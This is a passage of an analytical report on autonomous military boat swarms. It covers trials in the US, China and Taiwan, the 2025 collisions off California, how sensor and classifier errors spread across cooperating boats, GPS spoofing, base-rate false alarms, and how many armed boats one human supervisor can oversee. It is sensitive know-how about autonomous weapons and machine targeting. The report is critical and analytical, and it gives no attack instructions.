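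Warren's *Salaknib 2026* (2026), the US Army's own account of a different exercise, describes soldiers deploying a "swarm" across Casiguran Sound, in the Philippines, as a logistics ship brought in Philippine Army vehicles. The boats navigated by themselves, looked for possible threats and sent reports to people on shore. One soldier said they had escorted the ship from about six miles out. Military Times' *US Army tests autonomous boats during Philippine exercise* (2026) links these boats to Havoc, because Army photographs appear to show the company's name on a hull.

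These accounts may describe different events, because Burgess and Warren name different types of Army ship, and Warren mentions neither the number of boats nor any approaching vessel. The Army's account therefore confirms that soldiers used a group of boats to screen a ship, but not Lwin's claim that the boats countered a threat on their own.

Warren also quotes Ben Outlaw, an industry representative at the exercise, who said the boats could "find, fix, target, kill, and confirm" and had cut a commander's decision-making time "from hours to seconds". The exercise Warren describes consisted of watching and reporting, and he gives no timings.

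### Three boats and one detection

In the Joint Staff demonstration, three MARTAC boats patrolled in zigzags between set waypoints, looking for a target vessel. Each carried cameras, infrared sensors, radar and recognition software from TurbineOne, another American company. When the software on one boat confirmed that it had found the target, that boat sent a message to the other two over a radio network. All three then sped up, overtook the vessel and kept formation around it, according to Ocean News' *The US Navy Breaks New Ground with USV Autonomy*.

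The whole group therefore went to one contact, as the 2014 boats tended to do. The organisers may have wanted this, since their aim was to intercept a vessel. But it left none of the three boats on patrol for a second contact, and the published accounts do not include a run with two contacts.

Galdorisi, in *U.S. Navy Pushes ‘Edge of the Envelope’ to Enhance USV Autonomy*, concludes that the technology is "field ready". His article and the one in Ocean News share much of their wording, so they count as one account. Neither gives the number of runs, missed vessels, false alarms or operators, and the figure of one operator comes from the MarineLink column described earlier. The demonstration probably took place in 2025 or before, because Galdorisi writes that Pete Hegseth had announced changes to drone purchasing "earlier this year", and Ocean News dates that announcement to 2025.

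### Trials in China and Taiwan

The largest group on record sailed in 2018, when 56 small Chinese boats travelled together near the Wanshan islands in the South China Sea. They avoided reefs, changed formation and formed the outline of an aircraft carrier, according to Defense Mirror's *China Tests Unmanned Swarm Boats*, which relied on a Shanghai news website. Warrior Maven's *Video shows a swarm of 56 small, unmanned boats operating* identifies the maker as the Chinese company Yunzhou, notes that the boats did not appear to be armed and calls the demonstration rudimentary. Keeping formation is difficult because each boat has to avoid dozens of moving neighbours, but the display did not require the boats to investigate a contact or decide which of them should respond. They could have formed the outline by following a central plan, like the drones in Intel's light show.

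A drill off Zhuhai in March 2026 more closely resembled the American trials. Several 7.5-metre L30 patrol boats followed a route set by the local police's maritime command centre, watched an area with radar and cameras, and then blocked a simulated intruder from several directions. Footage of the drill appeared in Chinese media. Army Recognition's *China tests first autonomous maritime drone swarm to counter future US naval* (2026) calls it the first operational test of an L30 swarm and reports that decisions were distributed among the boats, while people were responsible for authorising the mission.

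The Chinese coverage suggests a larger role for the command centre. *最新画面公布!首次披露无人艇编队实战化区域值守演练*, a report on the Chinese news site 环球网, describes a command system that uses AI to generate a plan for dealing with the intruder, and boats that arrange themselves to surround it after they receive an order. Both descriptions may be true if the centre chooses the plan and the boats work out their own positions. The report adds that the boats can ram a vessel to disable it if necessary. An L30 can therefore go from blocking to using force without an extra weapon, and the reports do not make clear whether it needs a separate order to do so.

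In November 2025, the Taiwanese manufacturer Thunder Tiger controlled six of its SeaShark boats from a single command station, according to TVBS News' *Taiwan firm tests swarm control of six unmanned vessels* (2025). The boats completed tactical formations at a naval training site in Dapeng Bay, Taiwan. More than one person may have operated the station, and if the boats were steered directly from it, they were not a swarm in the sense used here.

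A trial in July 2026 used fewer boats but left more to their software. Two SeaSharks searched an area off Pingtung, in southern Taiwan, using Hivemind, software from the American company Shield AI. They found a vessel and escorted it out of the area, according to Quwa's *Taiwan’s Thunder Tiger Demonstrates Autonomous USV Teaming With Shield AI’s Hivemind*. Shield AI (2026) announced that Hivemind had planned the waypoints itself and combined radar, camera images and the identification signals that ships broadcast. By the companies' own wording, the trial was a first only for Hivemind on water. The US Navy had shown four boats dividing such work ten years earlier.

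### The accidents off California

Two accidents in the summer of 2025 give some of the most detailed public evidence of what can go wrong. On 23 June, a support boat was towing a USV out of Channel Islands Harbor when the USV's engine started. The USV accelerated past the support boat and capsized it, throwing its captain into the water. Rescuers recovered the captain, who declined medical attention, and the Navy ended the test early, according to DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat*.

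A Navy spokesperson said the USV had received "an inadvertent command that turned the engine on", but did not answer when DefenseScoop asked whether a person or a technical fault had sent it. The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) attributes the command to a person, which goes further than the Navy's statement.

The second accident happened in July, during a test meant to show off the Pentagon's best autonomous boats. One boat stalled. While officials were trying to fix a software fault, another boat hit its starboard side, rode over the deck and landed back in the water. Reuters obtained videos of the collision and reported that the boats came from Saronic and BlackSea Technologies, two competing American companies. The Maritime Executive, judging by their appearance, identified the stalled boat as a Corsair and the other as BlackSea's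 Global Autonomous Reconnaissance Craft (GARC), which seemed to continue on its course after the impact. BlackSea had already delivered more than 100 GARCs. Four people told Reuters that the boat towed in June was also from BlackSea.

One anonymous source with direct knowledge told Reuters that both accidents resulted from software failures and human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' onboard systems and external autonomy software. The Navy, Saronic and BlackSea all declined to comment. The explanation is plausible because when one company supplies the boat and another supplies the software that directs it, each product can pass its own tests and still mishandle a message from the other.

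After the July collision, the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), a Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, indefinitely paused a contract worth close to $20 million with L3Harris, two people told Reuters. The company provided autonomy software for some of the vessels, but nobody has publicly established that the software caused either accident. The Pentagon did not answer questions about the cause or the contract, and L3Harris said it stood behind the safety of its product.

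Neither accident proves that cooperation between boats failed. In June a single USV was under tow, and in July the two boats may not have been exchanging information. A shared picture of the area might have prevented the July collision, unless the boats already had one. The published accounts do not establish whether the boats were exchanging information, which would help greatly in judging whether cooperation makes boats safer.

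The accidents also show the limits of the Navy's announcements of success. In April 2025, its purchasing office for small uncrewed boats called a demonstration of the software that controlled BlackSea's vessels "a major step forward". Both accidents followed within about three months. The demonstration may well have gone as described, but it did not show how the boats would behave under tow or near another boat that had stalled.

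### What the trials did not test

Organisers held these trials in waters that their own side controlled, at times they chose. They usually supplied the intruder too, and in 2016 they taught the software in advance which types of craft to treat as hostile. A real attacker would pick the time, try to look harmless and perhaps interfere with the boats' radios. Galdorisi says the Joint Staff demonstration took place in a "simulated high threat environment" but does not explain what the threats were.

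At the BALTOPS 2026 exercise, a US Navy unit used its boats as attackers so that allied navies could practise defending themselves, according to The Maritime Executive's *U.S. Navy Tests Out Drone Bomb Boat for the First Time* (2026). The article does not report how either side did or whether the boats coordinated among themselves. The same unit later took part in a live firing in which one boat struck a target ship while another filmed it.

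Trials in sheltered water can also give developers false confidence. *无人艇自主往返航行近2200海里* (2026), a report in the Chinese newspaper Workers' Daily (工人日报), follows one uncrewed vessel of about 200 tonnes. In 2020 and 2021 it made nearly 30 voyages on Poyang Lake, covering more than 1,000 nautical miles, and practised meeting, overtaking and avoiding other vessels. Its developers thought it was ready for the sea, but off Zhoushan a single wave could push it three to five metres off course. The vessel then overcorrected and crossed its planned line, so it zigzagged. Boats in a group would have to leave room for each other to wander that much.

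The groups were also small. Trials in which the boats clearly had to decide which of them would deal with an intruder used two to six boats. The larger numbers come from a formation display and from a 2014 fleet in which people controlled some of the boats.

The most serious gap is the lack of figures on failure. Organisers have seldom published the number of attempts, without which a success rate can't be calculated. Even if a group completed 30 independent runs without a fault, its true failure rate could still be almost 10%, at 95% confidence. That limit would apply only to conditions like those in the 30 runs.

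### Why testing each boat alone is not enough

Customers often test boats individually before buying them. HII, for example, delivered two Watcher boats, based on its Romulus design, and completed sea tests with them in December 2025. Seapower's *HII/MetalCraft Marine Autonomous ROMULUS USV with HII Autonomy Successfully Passed a Critical* (2026), an HII press release, quotes a DIU memo stating that the Watcher can cross hundreds of miles by itself, wait in an assigned area and then sprint to intercept an uncooperative vessel. The release also lists "collaborative behaviors" among the features of HII's control software, but it reports a single boat's success as an interceptor and gives no results for boats working together.

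Testing boats one at a time is necessary, since a group of unreliable boats will not be reliable, but it covers very few of the situations a group can face. Suppose each boat can be in one of five states: patrolling, tracking a contact, trailing it, returning to base or stalled. Testing six boats individually means checking 6 × 5 = 30 cases, but together the boats can be in 5⁶ = 15,625 combinations of states. In general, *n* boats with *k* states each have *kⁿ* combinations.

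Radio links multiply the possible combinations of states. Six boats form 15 pairs, and if the link between each pair can either work or fail, each combination has 2¹⁵, or 32,768, versions.

| Boats | Cases when testing each boat alone | Combinations of boat states | Combinations including radio links |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 10 | 25 | 50 |
| 4 | 20 | 625 | 40,000 |
| 6 | 30 | 15,625 | 512 million |
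| 13 | 65 | about 1.2 billion | about 4 × 10³² |

These figures exaggerate the problem in one way, because many combinations are harmless or will never occur, and some are equivalent. If six boats were completely interchangeable, only the number in each state would matter, and the 15,625 combinations would shrink to 210. But boats in different places are not interchangeable, since a stalled boat is more dangerous in the path of a fast neighbour than at the edge of a formation. The table also leaves out speed, weather, other traffic and the order of events, all of which increase the number of cases.

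The July collision involved only two boats, one stalled and one moving fast. A stalled boat is fairly safe alone in open water, and a fast-moving boat may be working as intended. The danger came from having the two together, so neither maker would have found it by testing only its own boat.

Boats can also fail together because they share software. The Chinese vessel that zigzagged off Zhoushan had a similar problem with its three generators, which it carried so that the others could take over if one broke down. On a voyage in 2023, a fault in the power-management software made all three supply power at once, which damaged equipment and left the vessel drifting without electricity. Its developers restored one generator by rewriting the control settings remotely. Spare boats likewise offer no protection against a mistake in the program that they all run.

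Simulation lets engineers try far more combinations than they could at sea, but only under conditions they thought to include. For instance, the rescue boats that Gonzalez and colleagues trained in simulation met river currents that the model had left out. Sea trials can check whether a simulation predicts a group's behaviour correctly, provided the testers also try awkward cases, such as a second intruder or a boat that stalls mid-formation.

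Navies can also reduce the number of combinations by limiting what each boat can do. Six boats with three possible states each have 729 combinations, compared with 15,625 for five states. Developers are moving in the opposite direction. Brizzolara told reporters in 2016 that he wanted a large library of behaviours for each mission to draw on. Four boats with four behaviours each have 256 combinations, but with eight behaviours they have 4,096. A group that has passed its trials would therefore need to be tested again as a group whenever somebody adds a behaviour, especially if that behaviour is an attack.

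## How the group identifies vessels, and how errors spread

Software on each boat uses radar, camera images, and radio identification messages from other ships to give a vessel a label such as "patrol boat", which the boat shares with the rest of its group. If the label is wrong, every boat may act on it, and a supervisor who sees several boats reporting the same label may take that as confirmation.

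### From an echo to a label

Identification starts with a contact, which may be a single echo on one boat's radar. Software links successive detections of the same object into a track, a running estimate of its position, course and speed. Recognition software then labels the track, usually from a camera or infrared image. Militaries call this labelling automatic target recognition, where a "target" is any object the software looks for, whether or not anybody intends to attack it.

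Liu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Navigational Safety of Marine Surface Vehicles in Restricted Visibility*, compare the sensors that such boats carry.

| Sensor | What it contributes | What interferes with it |
|---|---|---|
| Marine radar | Distance and direction at long range | Echoes from waves, rain, other radars |
| Visible-light camera | A detailed image at medium range | Glare, darkness, haze, rain, snow |
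| Infrared camera | A heat image by day or night | Hot backgrounds, heavy rain |
| Automatic identification system (AIS), a radio transponder | A ship's name, position, course and speed at long range | Switched-off transponders, false signals, radio interference |
| Lidar, which measures distance with a laser | Precise shape at short range | Rain, haze, strong light, reflections from the water |

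Distance makes vessels harder to tell apart. The sharper of the two common types of marine radar can separate objects about half a degree to one degree apart. At 10 kilometres, one degree covers about 175 metres, so a fishing boat and a patrol boat sailing closer together than that could appear as one echo. Small ships are also hard to detect in infrared images because their edges look faint, and ripples, clouds and wakes cause both false and missed detections, according to the survey *Traditional and Recent Approaches for Infrared Small Target Detection* (2026).

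The software also has to work out which radar contact belongs to which transponder message. *NavEYE* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested a method for this with recordings from a ship sailing near Zhoushan, China, in normal visibility. For each pair, the software divides the differences in position, speed and course by their expected errors. It then squares the results, adds them up, takes the square root and rejects the pair if the final value is above 3.

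Suppose a radar contact and a transponder message give the same speed but positions 550 metres apart north to south, which is about the expected error. The expected error in course is 3 degrees. If the courses differ by 6 degrees, the score is √(1² + 2²) = 2.2, so the two may come from the same ship. If they differ by 9 degrees, the score is √(1² + 3²) = 3.2, and the software treats them as different ships.

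About 83% of the matches this method made were correct, compared with 32% to 60% for three older methods in ports and anchorages, where ships crowd together. A wrong match can give a warship the name of a nearby fishing boat. Matching camera images to tracks worked 97% of the time in open water but only 75% of the time in narrow channels.

Tracks can also jump when a sensor drops out. In a simulated loss of transponder data, switching straight to radar moved the ship's apparent position by 210 metres. Blending in a prediction from the earlier track cut the jump to 23 metres. The smoother track is more accurate, but it also hides a sign that one source has stopped reporting, so the display has to show the loss another way.

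Recognition software can learn misleading clues from its training images. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Hull First, Wake Second*, found that detectors often rely on a vessel's wake, which can be larger and clearer than the hull. They measured average precision, a score out of 100 that falls when a detector misses vessels or reports ones that aren't there. On about 10,000 images, many of them aerial, one widely used detector scored 57.3 overall but 45.5 on vessels with little or no wake. A detector designed to look for the hull first scored 61.8 overall and 54.6 on vessels with little or no wake. A fishing boat lying still over its nets has no wake, so an armed boat following another vessel could fail to detect the fishing boat beside that vessel.

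### False transponder data

International rules require a transponder on passenger ships and on vessels over 300 gross tons. Many fishing boats are smaller than that, so a missing signal is weak evidence that a vessel is hiding.

A transponder normally broadcasts the position that the ship's GPS receiver calculates. Transmitting counterfeit GPS signals, known as spoofing, can make many ships report false positions without their crews intending it. In *She Spoofed Sea Ships by the Sea Shore*, Raymaker, Von Brock and colleagues (2026) looked for spoofing in AIS data from more than 367,000 vessels, collected between late November 2024 and early February 2025. They searched for impossible movements that affected many ships in one area at the same time, such as jumps of several kilometres or speeds above 60 knots. They found 31 persistent hotspots, at least 22 of them with strong evidence of spoofing.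 One was in the Strait of Hormuz, the waterway beside Bandar Abbas, more than a year before the 2026 war with Iran.

Incidents in 2023 and 2024 made more than 100 vessels in the eastern Mediterranean appear to be at airports, according to *AIS-Based Maritime GNSS RFI Monitoring With Multi-Vessel Coherence and Communication-Integrity Artifact Mitigation* (2026). Some crews falsify their own signals, but a faulty transponder can also give a false position. *SeaSpoofFinder* (2026) cautions that AIS data alone is not enough to determine the cause, and its method flagged events around Amsterdam and Stockholm that may have been data faults. A group of armed boats should therefore not treat a false position as a sign of hostile intent.

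Radar can partly check a vessel's reported position, because it measures where the vessel is relative to the boat. But the boat needs to know its own position to compare the two, and spoofing can corrupt that position too. Several boats in the same area could all make this error, so agreement between them would not rule it out.

### Merging tracks from several boats

When two boats track the same vessel, their software has to recognise that it is the same one. Each boat measures direction relative to its own heading, so a small heading error shifts every position it reports. Li, Ye and colleagues (2026) calculate in *MMUSV-Sim* that an error of 1.2 degrees shifts the reported position of a vessel 200 metres away by about 4.2 metres sideways. At 5 kilometres, the same error would shift it by about 105 metres. The group might then show one vessel as two, or merge a warship and a fishing boat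 into a single track.

Merging can also make a track look more precise than it is. If two boats independently estimate a position, each with a typical error of 20 metres, averaging the estimates reduces the error to about 14 metres. But if the second boat only repeats the first boat's estimate, the error is still 20 metres. *On Pooling-Based Track Fusion Strategies* (2024) explains that software must account for such shared information, or the merged estimate will understate the error.

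The most detailed measurements of boats sharing what they detect come from simulation. Li and colleagues built a virtual sea with islands, ports and open water, where groups of two to four boats located other vessels by lidar. One boat alone had an average precision of about 64. Sharing raw lidar data raised this to 81, and sharing only the finished detections raised it to 77. Sharing raw data added under 5 points for vessels within 50 metres, but 28 points for those 150 to 200 metres away, which another boat may be closer to or see more clearly.

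The researchers then added random errors to the other boats' positions and headings, and delayed those boats' data. The table gives the average precision on the frames used for this test.

| Condition (typical size of error) | One boat alone | Sharing raw data | Sharing finished detections |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added error | 64.1 | 81.4 | 76.9 |
| 0.4 metres and 0.4 degrees | 64.1 | 78.4 | 74.0 |
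| 0.8 metres and 0.8 degrees | 64.1 | 68.2 | 65.6 |
| 1.2 metres and 1.2 degrees | 64.1 | 58.0 | 59.0 |
| Delay of 0.6 seconds | 64.1 | 72.8 | 70.1 |
| 1.2 metres, 1.2 degrees and 0.6 seconds | 64.1 | 53.5 | 55.1 |

At the largest position and heading error, all five sharing methods in the study did worse than one boat alone. That error is small by everyday standards. *How the Fusion of Onboard Sensors and V2X Data Can Improve* (2026), a simulation of motorway cars, assumes a typical satellite-positioning error of 2 metres. In road-vehicle tests reported in *mmCooper* (2025), one sharing method also did worse than no sharing once the position error exceeded 0.2 metres.

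Delay did less damage, but the longest delay tested was only 0.6 seconds. A vessel travelling at 20 knots covers about 6 metres in that time and more than 300 metres in half a minute. Boats that transmit rarely to avoid detection, or whose radios an enemy is jamming, could have much older data.

These results have other limits. The simulated vessels followed set paths, and the lidar reached only 200 metres, while ships at sea are often several nautical miles away. The software only had to locate vessels, not tell military ones from civilian ones. Training on the simulated data improved detection on real lidar recordings from single boats, which suggests that the virtual vessels were fairly realistic. However, real recordings from several boats working together remain scarce, so nobody can yet say how well the findings about sharing hold at sea.

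### A vessel's type and whether it may be attacked

Software can learn to recognise a certain model of patrol boat, but a picture of the hull cannot establish most of the other facts that determine whether anyone may attack it. Because the law requires attackers to distinguish civilians from military targets, those facts include who operates the boat, what it is doing, whether its crew has surrendered and who is nearby.

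Labelling whole types of craft as enemy, as in the 2016 Chesapeake Bay trial, can work if only the enemy uses them. But a neutral country may own the same type of patrol boat, and a boat normally used for fishing may sometimes carry mines.

*Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2021) separates accurate identification from justified belief. In one example, a soldier decides that a person is a civilian because the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières is helping them. The soldier is right, but only by luck, because the charity also helps combatants. A classifier that labels every grey hull "enemy" could also be right by luck, and a supervisor who sees only the label would have no way to tell.

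People also make these mistakes. *Developing a Trusted Human-AI Network for Humanitarian Benefit* (2021) describes an analysis of more than 2,000 incidents of civilian casualties, the vast majority of which involved human error. In some, forces attacked hospitals that had reported their location and displayed a red crescent. *Bad, mad, and cooked* (2022) suggests that AI could help prevent such errors by recognising protected symbols or warning that civilians have entered an area. Using recognition to find reasons to hold fire is safer than using it to find targets, because a false alarm would usually delay an attack instead of causing one. But it would be dangerous to treat a lack of warning as proof that no civilians are present.

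### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose there are 200 vessels in an area and 4 of them are hostile. A classifier flags 95% of hostile vessels and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. On average, it flags 4 × 0.95 = 3.8 hostile vessels and 196 × 0.05 = 9.8 harmless ones, so only 3.8 of its 13.6 alarms, or about 28%, are correct. A supervisor who trusted the 95% figure and approved an attack after every alarm would be approving attacks on harmless vessels about 72% of the time.

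The same classifier would look much better in a test with 100 hostile vessels and 100 harmless ones, where 95% of its alarms would be right. An exercise in which the organisers send an intruder into nearly empty water may overstate the classifier's reliability in a similar way.

Several boats could check each other's labels. The table assumes three boats look at every vessel, each with the same error rates as before. If their errors are independent, a mistake by one boat does not make the same mistake by another more likely.

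| Rule for raising an alarm | Hostile vessels flagged, out of 4 | Harmless vessels flagged, out of 196 | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One boat decides | 3.8 | 9.8 | 28% |
| Any of three independent boats | 4.0 | 28.0 | 13% |
| At least two of three independent boats | 4.0 | 1.4 | 74% |
| All three independent boats | 3.4 | 0.02 | 99% |
| All three boats, making identical errors | 3.8 | 9.8 | 28% |

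If three boats each mistake 5% of harmless vessels for hostile ones, and their errors are independent, all three will misidentify the same harmless vessel about once in 8,000 cases (0.05³). Requiring all three to agree therefore nearly eliminates false alarms, but it also makes the group miss more hostile vessels. If the boats run copies of the same software and make identical errors, their agreement provides no more evidence than one boat's identification.

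Real boats would probably fall between these extremes. They see a vessel from different angles, so the same software may make a mistake on one boat and not on another. But even if only a fifth of each boat's false alarms came from a cause that misled all three, about 2 harmless vessels would pass the unanimous test, and only about 63% of unanimous alarms would be right.

### Why separate programs can fail together

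A navy might try to make errors more independent by buying software from different suppliers. In a 1986 experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 programmers at two universities wrote programs to the same specification without communicating. According to *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), 24 of the programs failed in some cases, and they failed together more often than they would have if their failures had been independent.

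Machine-learning models show a similar pattern. Li, Sarna and Lin (2025), in *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models*, trained models on public collections of images, text and housing data, and found that models with similar designs tended to make the same errors. On images, some very different designs had only weakly related errors, so variety in design helps. Two suppliers might add little variety if both used similar designs and the same public photographs of ships.

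Voting cannot correct an error that every detector makes. *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection* (Nagao and Machida, 2026) illustrates this with two detectors examining a picture of a person, a bicycle and a dog. Both find the person, only one finds the bicycle, and neither finds the dog. A rule that accepts any detection reports the person and the bicycle, while a rule that requires agreement reports only the person. No voting rule can report the dog. Nagao and Machida propose measuring how often at least one detector is right and how often all of them are, because the reliability of any voting rule must lie between the two. They tested these measures in a driving simulator, but a navy could apply them to the labels that several boats gave to the same vessels.

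### What navies have published

The US Navy tried automatic target recognition on uncrewed boats off Troia, Portugal, in April 2025. In the Navy's own account, *Naval Engineers Control Unmanned Vessels Across Countries from Mission Operation Center*, Holloway (2025) quotes a Navy researcher on the benefits that would follow "when machines can reliably distinguish friend from foe". Holloway does not claim that the boats achieved this, and gives no error rate.

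Ocean News says the Joint Staff demonstration validated the concept of automatic recognition and targeting at sea. But one boat's label was enough to send all three boats after the vessel. Without published error rates, outsiders cannot tell how often the boats would chase the wrong vessel.

Academic researchers can compare recognition methods openly. *Automatic Target Recognition on Synthetic Aperture Radar Imagery* (Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf, 2020) compares methods for radar images using one popular public dataset, and also describes the dataset's weaknesses. Navies have a reason to be more secretive, since detailed error rates could show an enemy when the software performs badly. They could still give independent testers the rates of missed detections and false alarms, the conditions of each test and the number of errors that several boats made together, all of which a single accuracy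 figure would hide.

### What a supervisor needs to see

Suppose a display shows a red symbol marked "hostile patrol boat, 95%", with three boats assigned to the contact. The supervisor cannot judge that label without knowing where it came from, so the display would need to show at least the following.

| Information | Example | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Boat B's camera; boat A is repeating B's label | There is one observation behind the two reports |
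| Age | B took the image four minutes ago | At 20 knots, the vessel could now be 2.5 kilometres away |
| Confidence | In similar conditions, 28 of 100 such alarms were right | The 95% describes how many hostile vessels the software catches |
| Disagreement | Boat C's software labels the vessel "fishing boat" | A majority vote would hide this |

Operators of the NavEYE system can display transponder data, radar data and matched tracks as separate layers on a chart, which makes it easier to notice when a ship's reported position differs from its position on radar. Liu and colleagues demonstrated the display with recorded data but did not report testing whether it helped people catch wrong labels.

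Software can easily record an observation's source and age if each message keeps the name of the observing boat and the time of the observation. Confidence is harder to record, because the share of alarms that are correct depends on how many hostile vessels are in the area, which nobody knows exactly. A confidence figure from a trial in empty water would mislead in a busy strait.

A supervisor watching many boats has little time to read all four items for every contact. The display could list contacts with conflicting labels first and let the supervisor send another boat, preferably one with different recognition software, to look from a different angle.

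## How many boats one person can supervise

Researchers call the most vehicles one person can supervise without neglecting any of them the "fan-out". For boats, it depends on how often each one needs attention and for how long. It may be very large on a quiet patrol, but it can drop to two or three when several boats need decisions about an attack at the same time.

### The fan-out formula

Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, measure a robot's autonomy by its neglect time, which is how long it can work acceptably without its operator's attention. Interaction time is how long the operator then needs to get it working well again. For a boat, that might include reading a report, studying a camera image and giving an order. The formula is:

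fan-out = (neglect time ÷ interaction time) + 1

The division gives the number of other boats the operator can handle while one boat runs by itself, and adding 1 includes that boat in the total.

Suppose each boat can run for 180 seconds before it needs 30 seconds of attention. The fan-out, or the number of boats one operator can supervise, is 180 ÷ 30 + 1 = 7. After leaving the first boat, the operator spends 30 seconds on each of the other six and gets back to the first exactly 180 seconds later. If each decision takes 90 seconds, the fan-out falls to 180 ÷ 90 + 1 = 3.

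Olsen and Wood point out in *Fan-out* that one person can control more robots if each robot can be left alone for longer or needs shorter interactions. With armed boats, better navigation software lets a boat run for longer without taking decisions about force away from people, but shorter interactions may mean that somebody spends less time examining a target.

The formula assumes that the boats are all alike, work on separate tasks and need attention one after another. It also assumes that the operator knows at once which boat to turn to, switches between boats without losing time and never takes a break. Cooperating boats don't work on separate tasks, because when one leaves to inspect a contact, the others may have to change jobs too.

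When boats need attention at random times, several may need it at once, even if the operator supervises well below the calculated limit. For boats that each need 30 seconds of attention in every 210, the formula gives a limit of seven. With only four of these boats, there is about a 37% chance that when one needs attention, at least one of the other three does too.

Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Remote Supervision of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, simulated several identical drones with independent tasks and included the time drones spend waiting in their estimate of how many one person can supervise. Corbin, Kunzi and Yue (2009), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAV's*, list the three kinds of wait: while the operator solves the drone's problem, while the operator deals with other drones, and while the operator has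 not yet realized that the drone's situation has changed. Including these waits cut the predicted number of drones by up to 67%, and the third kind, loss of situation awareness, caused most of the delay.

A 67% cut would reduce the seven boats in the example to about two. Even when the simulated drones needed help only with exceptional problems, the cut was 36%, which would leave four boats. The percentages may differ for boats, which are slower than aircraft.

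### Eight decisions in three minutes

Suppose that eight boats each need a 90-second decision within the same three minutes. That is 8 × 90 = 720 seconds of work, and the supervisor has 180. The supervisor can make two of the decisions properly or spend 22.5 seconds on each of the eight. The six boats without a decision would hold their fire with a human in the loop, but with a human on the loop they could attack targets that nobody had reviewed.

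If the supervisor handles the boats in order, the eighth waits 630 seconds for its turn. A vessel travelling at 20 knots covers about 6.5 kilometres in that time, so the image that prompted the request would be badly out of date.

The average ratio is a poor guide when several boats need decisions at the same time. If each boat needed one 90-second decision after every 24 hours of running alone, the formula would give a fan-out of 961, but the same supervisor would fail with eight boats if all their requests came at once.

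Cooperating boats are especially likely to need help at the same time because one event can affect all of them. A fishing fleet entering the patrol area could trigger alarms on every boat, and so could a fault in the recognition software they share. If all eight requests concern the same ship, the supervisor may be able to treat them as one decision and finish in 90 seconds, but if they concern eight different vessels, the supervisor has to decide on each one separately.

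### One commander and about a hundred robots

Some of the most detailed workload measurements come from robots on land. The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) ran OFFSET (OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics), a programme in which small aircraft and ground robots searched mock towns at US Army training sites. Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023), in *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, studied two people who usually took turns commanding one team's robots during the final exercise, at Fort Campbell in November 2021.

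The commander wore a virtual-reality headset that showed a three-dimensional model of the town. The commander could point to a building and order a search. A central computer, called the dispatcher, then chose suitable robots nearby, and the robots planned their own routes. Before each mission, the team also wrote a plan, which the commander launched in stages.

Adams and colleagues answer the question in their title with "Yes!", but their count of 100 vehicles includes simulated ones. On the day distinguished visitors watched, the team had 91 real vehicles ready, and 74 of them set out in the first 35 minutes. The team then added 30 simulated vehicles, and the commander deployed 103 different vehicles, real and simulated. The largest group, with 140 real and 50 simulated vehicles, had two commanders.

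Software estimated the commander's workload every five seconds on a scale from 0 to 100, and the researchers counted 60 or above as overload. The software used heart rate, breathing and posture from a chest strap, speech from a microphone, and the noise level in the room.

| Period | Usable estimates | Estimates in overload | Longest unbroken overload |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 12 measured shifts | 12,181 | 377 (3%) | 4 minutes 15 seconds |
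| Visitors' day, first 35 minutes | 432 | 70 (16%) | 2 minutes 10 seconds |
| Visitors' day, rest of the shift | 1,216 | 57 (5%) | 3 minutes 35 seconds |

Commanders crossed the overload threshold in eight of the twelve shifts. The overall figure was 3%, but overload was concentrated in the periods when the commander was busiest. On the visitors' day, for example, it rose as the commander tried to free blocked vehicles and send out more.

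The longest overload had more to do with technical trouble than with the number of robots. It came the next day, while the radio network kept failing and the team was switching to 30 simulated vehicles. About half an hour later, the same commander had more than 100 simulated vehicles at work, and the workload estimates generally stayed within the normal range.

These estimates have serious weaknesses. The commanders could not wear an eye tracker under the headset, so the researchers estimated visual workload with an average from a model of one person supervising one large drone. That estimate could not rise when a commander had more to look at, although one commander judged that looking made up 35% of the work. Stress also raised the commanders' heart rates and probably made their physical workload look higher than it was.

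Both commanders had also worked on the project for four years and helped develop the system. A sailor with a few weeks' training might find the same job much harder.

Neither commander worked alone, so a navy that counted only the person giving orders would underestimate the crew it needed. Other team members watched for safety hazards, changed batteries and told the commander which tasks to order. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023), an account by an OFFSET team, describes five human roles. The commander followed the situation, an operator turned the mission plan into orders, and a "health engineer" monitored the network and the condition of individual robots. The other two roles covered operations and support in the field.

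### What carries over to boats

OFFSET is good evidence that a trained person can start, watch and redirect a large group of vehicles if the software chooses which ones to use and their routes. Boats may be easier to supervise in some respects. They can run for hours or days, while OFFSET's aircraft had to return for new batteries after 10 to 20 minutes, and open water has fewer obstacles than a town with power lines.

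Target identification carries over much less well. DARPA marked enemies, civilians and clues with printed square codes that a cheap camera could read and software could look up, so the commander rarely had to wonder whether an "enemy" was really an enemy. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that recognition software that made more errors, or a display that showed the software's confidence, might increase the workload. A supervisor at sea would face this problem, as well as vessels that look alike and transponders that give false positions.

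The stakes were also lower because a hasty decision could not kill the wrong person. A robot "neutralised" a simulated enemy by exchanging a Bluetooth signal with a device. The study measured the commanders' workload but not how well they judged targets. A commander with a normal workload can still approve the wrong attack, perhaps because they have stopped checking.

The commanders worked close to the robots and usually had a fast data link. One commander said that when the link slowed down, the display was at least half a minute out of date: "We were flying blind." The team kept sending out robots anyway. This is a worrying precedent for armed boats, because an enemy would try to jam their radios.

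The shifts lasted 1 to 3.5 hours, and one commander felt physically tired towards the end of those longer than three hours. Boats might need supervision around the clock, so a navy would have to plan for several shifts and for handovers between supervisors.

### Why cooperation makes supervision harder

In *The Question of Swarms Control*, Verbruggen (2019) reviewed the technical research on swarms for a European network of think tanks and found several obstacles to human control. One is that a person can send orders only to a swarm's individual members, while the behaviour of the group results from how those members respond to each other.

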